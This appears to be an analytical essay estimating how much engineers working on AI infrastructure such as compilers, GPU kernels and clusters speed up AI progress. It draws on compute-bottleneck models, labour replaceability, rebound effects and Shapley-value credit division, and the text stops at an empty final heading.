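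Suppose the weights are equal and ρ is −0.5. If the company doubles its labour and keeps its compute fixed, the bracket becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 2^−0.5 = 0.854. Raising this to the power 1/ρ = −2 gives 1.37, so progress would be 1.37 times as fast. Even with unlimited labour, the second term would fall to zero and progress would be only 0.5^−2 = 4 times as fast.

| ρ | 1% more labour | 2 times as much | 10 times as much | 1,000 times as much | Unlimited |
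|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2.00× | 2× |
| −0.5 | +0.5% | 1.37× | 2.31× | 3.76× | 4× |
| −0.2 | +0.5% | 1.40× | 2.77× | 10.4× | 32× |
| 0 | +0.5% | 1.41× | 3.16× | 31.6× | no limit |

The row for −1 matches the researcher who spends half of each week waiting, because Amdahl's law is a special case of this formula.

The 1% column matters most to a single engineer. In every row, a tool that makes researchers 1% more productive raises output by 0.5%, because labour's weight is 0.5. The engineer can therefore estimate the effect from the input's share without knowing ρ. If AI replaced the whole research staff, however, the speed-up would range from twofold to 30-fold depending on ρ.

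The share is nearly enough, but not quite, because companies take time to adjust. If the programs that load training data never keep the GPUs waiting, making those programs faster gains nothing at first. But when the company plans its next cluster, it can buy fewer CPUs and spend the savings on GPUs.

### How far compute limits research

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each member of staff, with every copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply labour by 900, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports their guesses, which were that progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

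Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog. They also saw ways to learn more from the same compute, such as catching subtle mistakes in advance and stopping unpromising experiments early, but disagreed about how much this would help. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. For example, one researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not improve GPT-2.

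In the formula with equal weights, 900 times as much labour gives a twofold speed-up if ρ is −1 and a 20-fold speed-up if ρ is about −0.07. The five researchers' guesses are therefore consistent with almost every position in the dispute. The interviewers also found the researchers through their own professional networks.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson sets out the case that compute is a fairly weak limit. A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in which AI keeps improving AI software without needing more chips. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at somewhere between 2 and about 100 times. One study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of −0.4 and a cap of about 6 times.

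Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these numbers to AI research. The studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, because companies reorganise their work to suit whatever is plentiful, and fast AI researchers might reorganise in weeks. More efficient algorithms would also let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

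A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't make more of them possible because the largest runs keep growing too. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, but that software progress has not slowed. Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. If so, limited compute would barely slow an explosion at first but could stop it later. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion that increases effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

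One critic objected that the formula gives absurd results for tiny teams. The critic imagined a company with today's compute but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than normal. Someone in Bob's world could apply the formula with the same equal weights and conclude that a billion brilliant researchers would make progress only a few times as fast as Bob, yet today's companies are clearly much faster than that.

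This objection is correct about the weights but doesn't refute the formula. The equal weights describe today's balance, in which companies want both more staff and more chips. In Bob's world, more compute would be nearly worthless because Bob couldn't use the compute he already had. If labour were a ten-thousandth of today's, then under the formula with today's weights and a ρ of −0.5, progress would be about 2,550 times slower than now. Unlimited labour would then speed Bob's company up about 10,000-fold rather than fourfold.

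The critic's historical argument is harder to answer. Compute for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since AlexNet, and the number of researchers perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If ρ were strongly negative, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but that share is growing. Davidson accepted this as strong evidence against the simple version of the formula. It is weaker evidence against a version that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, since their number has not grown much, if at all.

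In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones is more pessimistic about what clever machines can do by themselves. In his model, research consists of many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The effect of a small improvement in the machines is again proportional to their share of spending, which is about a third in research generally. For large improvements, Jones usually assumes bottlenecks as strong as those in Amdahl's law. Under that assumption, research would speed up by a factor of only 2.25 even if machines became infinitely good at their present tasks.

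Amdahl's law alone would give a speedup of 1.5 in this case. The model gives more because the laboratory no longer has to pay for the machines' tasks, so its budget covers 1.5 times as much human work. If AI did half of the machines' tasks, and microscopes and other equipment did the rest, even infinitely capable AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.44.

The results change greatly when AI also takes over human tasks. With infinitely capable AI, taking over a quarter of those tasks would make research up to 4 times as fast, and taking over 90% up to 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones therefore thinks the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. As evidence that bottlenecks are strong, he points out that computers sped up statistical calculations vastly but economics far less. But he allows that progress could be enormous in fields such as software design,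 where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research lies somewhere between software design and experimental science.

### Attempts to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily AI companies can replace people with compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. A company that could easily replace people with compute should have responded by buying far more compute per employee.

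In their simplest analysis, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.6% rise in compute per employee. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, at which compute would set no limit. When they instead counted how many frontier-sized experiments each company could run, the same data gave a response close to zero, which supports the opposite conclusion, that extra staff would be almost useless without more experiments.

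The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. As a result, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data, which makes the second analysis especially doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

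Looking at individual inventions, Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. A commenter on the same post guessed that with the same human researchers, cutting compute to a fifth would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. On a logarithmic scale, this means that 1% more compute speeds up algorithmic progress by about 0.4%. If the guess is roughly right, better chips and compilers help AI in two ways, by making training cheaper and by letting researchers test more ideas.

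Time can also be a bottleneck, even when compute is plentiful. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies the months it takes to train each new generation of models as a second major obstacle. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mention that developers might get around this by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run. They also say that the evidence on compute is mixed and that more data are needed.

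Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question. Existing studies often measure research effort by counting published papers in one field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a design feature that came largely from work on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill estimate that doubling research effort has more than doubled software efficiency, which would be enough for an explosion if compute didn't matter. When they assume that compute accounts for two-thirds of the effect of research spending, their estimates fall by about two-thirds, to below the threshold for an explosion.

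They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. They don't expect experiments to settle everything, because a test at frontier scale needs a frontier company's chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper but weaker alternative, in which companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

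### Tools with many other uses

General tools such as Linux, GCC and Git also speed up work unrelated to AI. How much an improvement to such a tool speeds up AI depends on the share of AI developers' work that relies on it. AI's share of the total benefit depends on AI developers' share of the tool's use.

Suppose Git takes up 1% of an AI programmer's time, and one Git user in 200 works on AI models. A version of Git that cuts the time for every command by 10% saves AI programmers 0.1% of their time, however many other people use it. They receive about 0.5% of all the time saved, and the rest goes to people writing other software, such as banking software and games.

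AI's share of a tool's use also affects how much an engineer's work speeds up AI progress when each improvement helps different users. An engineer who fixes 200 bugs a year, each affecting a different kind of program, may fix only one that matters to an AI developer. By contrast, every improvement to the part of a compiler that all programs use helps AI developers.

The right way to measure AI's share depends on what the tool saves. Git mainly saves people's time, so it makes sense to count people. For a data-centre compiler, which mainly saves computing time, the measure should be processor hours, because a frontier company might employ a tiny fraction of the compiler's users but run the compiled programs on an enormous number of machines.

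AI's share also includes safety researchers, who use many of the same tools to study how to make AI systems reliable and controllable. An improvement may help them more or less than it helps the teams that make models more capable. Suppose salaries make up two-thirds of the cost of safety research and one-third of the cost of capabilities research, and compute makes up the rest. By the spending rule, a tool that makes all researchers 1% more productive raises safety research by 0.67% and capabilities research by 0.33%. A chip that provides 1% more compute for the same money raises safety research by 0.33% and capabilities research by 0.67%.

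Some work that makes AI safer gains little from faster computing. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute the vaccines. Similarly, better compilers can help a security team find software flaws sooner, but they don't speed up opening a vaccine factory or passing a law.

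## What would have happened without the contributor

An engineer who makes AI training 1% cheaper may have advanced AI by less than the full value of that saving, because the company might otherwise have hired somebody else, or another programmer might have had the same idea a few months later. The counterfactual effect also depends on how AI developers and their customers respond to cheaper computation.

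### Someone else would take the job

In the LessWrong thread about work that might hasten AGI, Logan Zoellner advised people to join whichever company would make them best at machine learning. Zoellner argued that Google, OpenAI and a thousand other companies hire somebody every day, and that person will probably advance AI. Given two candidates for a job, Zoellner would rather the company hire the one who worries more about safety. Zoellner also saw little benefit in refusing such jobs, because stopping AI would require everyone to refuse at once, and nobody can know whether compilers, hardware or something else will provide the decisive advance.

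lc called this worse than the worst advice imaginable and compared it to joining the SS to reform it from the inside. If everyone followed it, lc argued, the result would be no different from the present situation. Zoellner thought the comparison uncharitable, because technology is morally neutral and safe AI would be enormously good.

They disagree mainly about whose choice to consider. Zoellner considers one person who refuses a job while everybody else carries on, and lc considers everyone who might follow the advice. A group that refuses together could achieve something that one person can't. But even when only one person refuses, the company won't necessarily find a replacement.

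80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, an article from a careers advice organisation, uses supply and demand to estimate how many extra jobs exist when one more person is willing to do them. Suppose *Q* people work in an occupation and a newcomer joins, which lowers the wage by a small fraction *f*. Let *D* be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1%. Let *S* be the elasticity of supply, the percentage of workers who leave when wages fall by 1%. Employers then create *fDQ* jobs and *fSQ* people leave. Together these make room for the newcomer:

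*fDQ* + *fSQ* = 1, so *fQ* = 1/(*D* + *S*)

extra jobs = *fDQ* = *D*/(*D* + *S*)

If *D* is 1 and *S* is 2, the newcomer adds a third of a job on average, and somebody else would have done the other two-thirds of the work.

The number of jobs a newcomer adds to an occupation varies a lot. 80,000 Hours suggests that a newcomer to banking or consultancy adds less than half a job, because people in those industries can easily move to others. Charity workers are more reluctant to leave, so a newcomer there may add between half a job and a whole one. If a regulator fixes the number of places, as with some medical training, a newcomer adds none. If an employer hires everyone who meets a very high standard, a newcomer adds almost a whole job.

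In work on AI tools, one more applicant probably adds anywhere from zero to nearly one engineer, depending on the employer. A compiler team with money for exactly ten posts will have ten engineers whoever applies, while a chip company that has hunted for a GPU kernel specialist for a year without success gains nearly a whole engineer when one accepts. Figures for other occupations are of limited use here because labour supply responds differently in each occupation. *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (2025) therefore estimates separate supply elasticities for different occupations, using German records of people changing jobs.

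The number of jobs is only part of the calculation, because people differ in skill and the displaced workers do something else. Suppose the newcomer contributes 20% more to AI than a typical engineer in the same job, and the people who leave take jobs that contribute a quarter as much. Measured in typical engineers, the net effect is

1.2 − 2/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 0.7

If the displaced people instead found equally useful jobs at other AI companies, the effect would be the full 1.2. So someone can be easy to replace at one company and still add a lot to AI as a whole. The relevant elasticity of supply is that of the whole field, which people leave less readily than they leave one employer.

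### Whether one person can affect a market

A single newcomer can create a third of a job on average, even though hiring usually stays the same. In an example from 80,000 Hours, the newcomer lowers the wage from $15.01 to $15.00, which few employers would notice. But occasionally a company is just at the point where one more applicant leads it to expand. 80,000 Hours therefore argues that if a thousand newcomers would have an effect, one newcomer has a thousandth of that effect on average.

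Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning for decades, often using chickens as the example. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. A shopper who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken:

1/25 × 25 = 1

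The crate size cancels out, so Kagan concludes that the expected effect is about one chicken even if the shopper doesn't know how the butcher places orders.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replies that people often know enough to rule this out. In one example, a man called Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. An extra customer could be number 18,001, but the chance is far below the 1 in 5,000 that Kagan's reasoning needs, so the expected effect is close to zero. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar slack at every stage, such as meat that expires on the shelf and becomes dog food. This slack almost certainly absorbs the effect of one purchase before it reaches a farm.

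Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept that such cases are possible but argue that they are unusual. They start from an estimate that farmers produce about 0.76 more chickens for each extra chicken people buy, so a million extra purchases lead to about 760,000 more chickens. That total is the sum of the individual purchases' effects, so those effects can't all be far below 0.76. A million purchases spread over the United States in a week come to fewer than three per supermarket, so it would be strange if the first had almost no effect and later ones had a large effect.

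Their second argument relies on the shopper's ignorance. Even if production rises in large, irregular jumps, a shopper who can't predict national sales to within a few million chickens doesn't know how close the next jump is. Averaging over the possibilities brings the expected effect of one purchase close to the large-scale average. In an illustrative calculation, Isaacs and colleagues find that the expected effect is at least 0.68 chickens.

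Slack need not absorb the effect of a purchase. If a shop always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell, its orders still rise when its sales do. If only one in ten changes in sales affected a farm, a million purchases would also lose nine-tenths of their effect, and the measured 0.76 already includes any such loss.

This argument is convincing for a large market that nobody can observe in detail. But Budolfson's T-shirt example describes some AI tools well, because engineers can measure the slack. Engineers who write a program that loads training data, for example, can check whether the GPUs ever wait for it. By contrast, suppose a better compiler reduces a company's needs by ten GPUs, and the company buys them in racks of 72. Most likely it will buy the same number of racks. But if the engineer doesn't know how close the company is to needing another rack, there is a 10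 in 72 chance that it buys one fewer, so the average saving is still ten GPUs.

### Inventions that others would soon have made

Ideas can be replaceable too. If someone else would have found the same improvement a year later, its inventor has brought it forward by a year. If it raises effective compute by 1% at every frontier developer, AI reaches each level of capability during that year 1.1 to 1.6 days sooner than it otherwise would. After that, the gain disappears, apart from anything developers achieved because of the head start.

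Many famous inventions had more than one inventor. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* notes that Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 150 such cases in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton also observed that people had repeatedly and independently discovered multiple discovery itself.

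Lists of independent discoveries leave out ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks for evidence on how common such ideas are. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects would end that way. In structural biology, where nearly all researchers submit their results to one database, more than one team was independently working on 2.9% of proteins. Only about 0.02% of US patents had a competing inventor.

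If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is *p* each year, then

chance that nobody has found it after *n* years = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a *p* of 2% to 3%, the chance that an idea is still missing after 20 years is 54% to 67%. But more people pursue ideas that look important. For example, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. As an illustration, Clancy supposes that *p* might be 10% for an important idea, which would lower the 20-year chance to 12%. *p* may also change as a field develops.

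Developers have sometimes built similar tools at nearly the same time. Mercurial appeared within weeks of Git. In December 2021, less than six months before FlashAttention, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google described a way to calculate exact attention in pieces without storing the whole grid of scores. They mainly wanted to save memory, and someone still had to make the calculation fast on a GPU, which FlashAttention did. But attention was an obvious bottleneck and other people were already close to the solution, so without FlashAttention, fast attention might have arrived only a year or two later.

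Somebody else is more likely to find a large gain from an obvious bottleneck than a small one that nobody is looking for. Suppose that, without the contributor, somebody else would have a 50% chance each year of finding a 1% improvement. After three years, there is a 12.5% chance that nobody would have found it, so its expected benefit has fallen from 1.1–1.6 days to about 3–5 hours. If the yearly chance were 2.5%, about 93% of the benefit would remain. An engineer who fixes an obscure fault in a little-used library might therefore have a more lasting effect than the size of the fault suggests.

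Rediscovery matters more when work is secret, because people can't copy what they don't know about. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians were partly isolated from each other and often developed different subjects. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years before learning that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. An improvement kept inside one AI company may likewise remain unknown to its competitors for years, but it also helps only that company.

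When somebody makes a discovery first, the people who would have made it later can work on other things. If they use that time to make a different improvement, the first discoverer gets some credit for that too.

### Cheaper computation and the demand for it

If each chip does 20% more calculation, AI developers could do the same work with about 17% fewer chips. In practice, cheaper calculation makes more uses worthwhile, so they do more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. When it is strong enough to raise total use of the resource, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

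The size of the rebound depends on the elasticity of demand for calculation, ε. Suppose competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price of calculation falls by a factor of 1.2. If ε stays constant, then

calculation done rises by a factor of 1.2^ε

chips used change by a factor of 1.2^ε / 1.2

| Elasticity of demand | Calculation done | Chips used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | +15% | −4% |
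| 1 | +20% | no change |
| 1.1 | +22% | +2% |
| 1.5 | +31% | +10% |

Current estimates are close to the middle of this table. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put the short-run elasticity for language models just above one and see little scope for a Jevons paradox. Lisk (2026) estimated elasticities on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. The average was 0.78 or 1.10, depending on the assumed size of the potential market.

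Lisk's estimates concern the price of each type of model, so they include customers who switch from another type. If all models became cheaper together, fewer customers would switch and the elasticity would be lower. The long-run elasticity could be higher, because companies need time to build products that were too expensive before. So neither study settles whether more efficient AI software increases the number of chips in use.

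A price cut in the summer of 2026 shows how much switching between providers can matter. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that discounts of up to 90% on OpenAI's Luna model raised its daily use 13.8-fold, and discounts of up to 60% on its Terra model raised daily use 5.6-fold. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra. But roughly three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from OpenAI's competitors. Both models were also only a few weeks old, and their combined use was even higher in the days after OpenRouter's discount ended. The figures are therefore a poor guide to overall demand for AI.

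Work on tools can reach customers through lower prices. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI reports that its Sol model rewrote GPU kernels under human direction, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Experiments that Sol designed and ran made token generation over 15% more efficient. OpenAI then lowered Luna's list price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, but left Sol's unchanged. The kernels can explain only a small part of Luna's 80% cut, and savings that don't lower a model's price don't lead customers to use it more.

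Wider use can also pay for the next model. If prices fall by the full saving, customers' total spending changes by the same percentage as the number of chips used. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 20% efficiency gain raises a company's revenue by 10%, and its training budget grows by the same percentage if it spends a fixed share of revenue on training. With an elasticity of 0.78, the training budget would fall by 4%. If the company instead keeps its prices the same, and running models uses up half of its revenue, the efficiency gain frees about 8% of revenue for training, whatever the elasticity.

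The estimate of 1.1 to 1.6 days for a 1% improvement assumes that developers' spending stays constant, equivalent to an elasticity of one. An elasticity of 1.5 would raise the estimate to between 1.6 and 2.4 days. However, the published elasticities concern customers who run finished models, and developers may respond differently when training gets cheaper. A chip shortage would also limit the rebound, because if factories can't make more chips, extra demand raises their price instead of their number. A 20% efficiency gain then produces only 20% more computation.

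### Dividing credit when everyone was necessary

Suppose a new chip and a new compiler together make an AI system worth 100 units, and are useless without each other. Without the chip's designers the system would be worth nothing, so their counterfactual effect is 100. The same is true of the compiler's engineers. The two effects add up to 200, twice what the groups achieved together.

Contributors' individual counterfactual effects can add up to less than their combined effect. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero. Sempere proposes using Shapley values, which average what each contributor adds across every possible order of arrival.

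| Order of arrival | Added by the chip | Added by the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, then compiler | 0 | 100 |
| Compiler, then chip | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 50 |

Newton and Leibniz also get half each, because whoever comes first adds everything. Shapley values add up to the total, give equal shares to interchangeable contributors, and give nothing to anyone who never makes a difference. They are the only method that has these properties and also follows a rule for adding up the shares from separate projects.

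The Shapley value method gives credit even to people whom an employer could easily replace. Suppose an organisation has a job worth 100 units and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do. Each applicant's counterfactual effect is zero, and the organisation's is 100. The Shapley values are 8.3 for each applicant and 75 for the organisation, so most of the credit goes to whoever created the job.

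Sempere also applies the method to harm. Suppose ten people each copy GPT-2 and release it, and the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. The damage would have happened without any one of them, so each person's counterfactual effect is zero. Each person's Shapley value is a tenth of the damage. This matches the intuition behind lc's reply to Zoellner, that "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse when everyone uses it.

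Another argument for Shapley values is that people who each maximise their own counterfactual effect can do worse as a group. In one of Sempere's examples, 20 people can either join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100, or work alone and produce 10 each. Each person's counterfactual effect is 100 in the joint project and 10 alone, so joining looks better. But they would produce 200 in total by working alone. Each person's Shapley value is also higher alone, at 10, than in the joint project, where it is 5.

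Counterfactuals can still be the right basis for decisions in this example. If the other 19 people have committed to the joint project, the twentieth does add 100 by joining and only 10 by working alone. The mistake is to let each person decide separately. If the 20 can agree on a plan, they should compare the plans as a group, and the counterfactual comparison of 200 with 100 then gives the right answer.

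Shapley values can also lead to bad choices. Suppose an engineer can take a job worth 3 units that an equally good engineer has already agreed to do, or start a project worth 1 unit that nobody else would do. If both engineers take the job, each gets a Shapley value of 1.5, which is more than the 1 unit from the project. But joining the job adds nothing to the total, while starting the project would raise it from 3 to 4. This case is a counterexample to Sempere's informal proof that people who maximise their Shapley value per dollar also maximise the total.

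Shapley values also depend on how one counts contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. If the government that provides the vaccines counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 people. If the government counts as ten necessary agencies, the share is about 45,000, although the charity has done the same work. AI systems depend on thousands of tools, so an engineer's share could vary widely depending on whether PyTorch counts as one contributor or several hundred.

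For an engineer choosing a job, the counterfactual effect is a better guide than Shapley values, provided it includes how other people will respond. Shapley values are more useful for dividing a prize or blame among people who have already done the work.

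## Estimating one engineer's effect

On a forum about AI risk, one writer tried to put a number on the harm from a single small project. A machine-learning engineer was building a tool to automate part of coding, and other users had said it would be bad for the world because it would hasten advanced AI. The writer took that claim as given and asked how large the harm would be. Assuming the project took 400 hours, or a fifth of a working year, the writer estimated that it would shorten the lives of people now alive by about 17 years in total. A year has 8,760 hours, so each hour of work would cost about 370 hours of life:

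17 × 8,760 / 400 ≈ 370

Seventeen years sounds like a lot for a side project, but spread over 8 billion people it comes to 0.07 seconds each. It is possible to work backwards from this to the effect on AI. Suppose advanced AI has a chance *p* of killing everyone, whenever it arrives. Bringing it forward by a time *t* then costs each person *p* × *t* of life on average, so

*p* × *t* = 0.07 seconds

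If *p* is 10%, the project brings AI forward by 0.7 seconds, and a full year of such work brings it forward by about 3 seconds. If *p* is 50%, the year's work brings it forward by less than a second. The effect would be even smaller if part of the 17 years came from a higher chance of disaster due to safety researchers having less time to prepare.

### Objections to the forum estimate

One reader objected that the reasoning would count against every improvement in computing, since people have long used computers to design better computers. Chip designers once cut the pattern for each transistor by hand from a plastic film called rubylith, until the chip-design pioneer Carver Mead realised that they didn't need to. The reader thought the engineer would take the concern more seriously if someone showed what was harmful about this particular project. An argument that applies to all of computing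 could still be right, since each improvement might do a little harm. But it doesn't help an engineer choose between projects unless its conclusions differ from one project to another.

Another reader pointed out that everything looks harmful if one counts only the harms. The writer replied that the engineer already knew the benefits, and that none the writer could think of came close to the harm in size. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In its economic model, users receive roughly 1,000 times as much value as developers spend on creating the software. An hour's work on an average project would then be worth about 1,000 hours of a programmer's pay to its users, compared with a loss of 370 hours of life. Even if an hour of life is worth several times an hour's pay, the benefit and the harm would be of similar size.

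The figure of 1,000 comes from a model rather than a direct measurement. Estimates that all widely used open-source software would cost $4.15 billion to write and is worth $8.8 trillion to its users imply a higher ratio, about 2,100. But *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) warns that the method behind these estimates focuses on lines of code and leaves out maintenance and non-technical work. An average is also a poor guide to the effect of a side project that may never find many users, although a tool nobody uses does little harm.

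A third reader thought that the main risk came from work that advances the frontier, which mostly happens at the largest AI companies. Other AI projects might even slow progress by distracting people from frontier work, though they might also draw more people into the field. This reader would have asked whether the tool could speed up researchers at those companies, and whether they would use it or something it had inspired. The writer agreed that an average over all projects might be a poor guide to this one. The writer also saw that the side project could be good if the engineer would otherwise have joined a frontier company, but not if they would have stayed out of AI.

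The writer later noticed a more basic flaw. If nobody can change the odds that AI goes well, bringing it forward might do more good than harm, because people would enjoy the benefits for longer. Suppose AI goes badly with probability *p*, and life after a good outcome is better than life now by a fraction *v*. If AI arrives earlier by a time *t*, each person loses an average of *p* × *t* from the chance of a bad outcome and gains an average of (1 − *p*) × *v* × *t* from the chance of a good one. The gain is larger whenever *v* is more than *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 11% when *p* is 10%. The sign of the estimate therefore depends on whether extra time makes AI safer.

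### A formula for one year of work

The effect on timing is easier to estimate than the harm. In one year, AI advances by a year's worth of progress. If a group of people supplies a certain share of that progress, each of them brings AI forward by that share of a year divided by the size of the group, on average. Many engineers' work only partly concerns AI, and other people would have done some of it anyway, so the full formula is

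time brought forward per year of work = (share of progress / number of people) × AI's share of the tool's use × fraction not replaced

Consider an engineer who works full-time on GPU kernels, compilers or clusters for AI. Byrnes's breakdown of the falling cost of matching GPT-2 attributes 14% of the progress to optimisation for particular hardware. Suppose 10,000 engineers do this work. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the average engineer brings AI forward by

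0.14 / 10,000 × 525,600 ≈ 7.4 minutes

If only a third of the work is additional, as in the earlier hiring example, the estimate falls to 2.5 minutes per year. At that rate, a 40-year career would bring AI forward by about an hour and 40 minutes.

| Job | Share of progress | People (assumed) | AI's share of use | Before replacement | If one third is additional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems engineer | 14% | 10,000 | 100% | 7.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
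| General compiler engineer | 14% | 10,000 | 5% | 22 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Frontier researcher | 25% | 5,000 | 100% | 26 minutes | 9 minutes |

The 25% is the share for better learning algorithms in Byrnes's breakdown. Both headcounts and the compiler engineer's 5% are assumptions. Companies' own staff numbers would not give the headcounts needed here, because their categories are different. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "researcher" for anyone in the company's research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

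The number of people also has to be in full-time equivalents. If 5% of a compiler engineer's improvements matter to AI, that engineer counts as a twentieth of a person. For an engineer who works on a part of the compiler that every program uses, that percentage should be nearly 100%, but the share of progress should be much smaller than 14%, because most such code isn't a bottleneck for AI.

By these figures, a frontier researcher has 3.6 times the effect of an AI systems engineer and about 71 times the effect of a general compiler engineer. The forum guess that 40 people could join NextSilicon for less risk than one person in capabilities research falls between those ratios. The formula gives 40 to 1 for an engineer whose work gets 9% of its use from AI, though NextSilicon makes chips, which account for a different share of AI progress.

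### Which assumptions matter most

The 14% is probably too high for this purpose. Byrnes was explaining why it became cheaper to match an old model, so the breakdown leaves out growth in spending, which accounts for much of the progress at the frontier. A gain of 2.5× over seven years is about 1.14× a year, while effective compute grows 10 to 30 times a year. The share of frontier progress is therefore between

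ln(1.14) / ln(30) ≈ 4% and ln(1.14) / ln(10) ≈ 6%

That reduces the systems engineer's 7.4 minutes to between 2 and 3. The same correction reduces the frontier researcher's 26 minutes to between 7 and 10, so the comparison between the two jobs doesn't change. The share may also be higher than 4–6%, because people describing progress tend to credit chips with the work of engineers who restore utilisation.

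The next table starts from the systems engineer's 2.5 minutes and changes one assumption at a time. The ranges are guesses.

| Assumption | Range | Time brought forward per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of progress | 4% to 25% | 42 seconds to 4.4 minutes |
| Number of people | 50,000 to 3,000 | 29 seconds to 8.2 minutes |
| Fraction not replaced | 5% to 100% | 22 seconds to 7.4 minutes |
| AI's share of the tool's use | 1% to 100% | 1.5 seconds to 2.5 minutes |

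AI's share of use makes the most difference between tools, and it is the easiest assumption for an engineer to check, since people who report bugs and request features often say what they use the tool for. For someone who already works only on AI, the headcount and the replacement fraction matter most. The estimate is about one second if the first three assumptions all take their lowest values, and 44 minutes if they all take their highest.

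These assumptions are related. In a specialty with few experts, the headcount is low and replacements are hard to find, and both raise the estimate. An engineer with rare skills could therefore have a much larger effect than the average engineer.

The formula also assumes that one more person adds as much as the average person already there. But people working on the same problem often duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites a statistical review of studies of this effect. If the output of *N* people is proportional to *N*^λ, one more person adds λ times the average. With a λ of 0.5, the 7.4 minutes become 3.7. Forethought's model also assumes that returns get worse as software approaches its efficiency limits, and the same must be true for engineers who raise utilisation.

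A final assumption is that a head start keeps its length. Suppose progress is twice as fast by the time AI reaches some level. If it is faster only because companies have more money and chips, a head start of seven minutes shrinks to three and a half, since the same amount of progress takes half as long. But if progress is faster because AI speeds up research, the head start doesn't shrink, because the engineer's contribution also brought that speedup forward by seven minutes.

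### Why the average misleads

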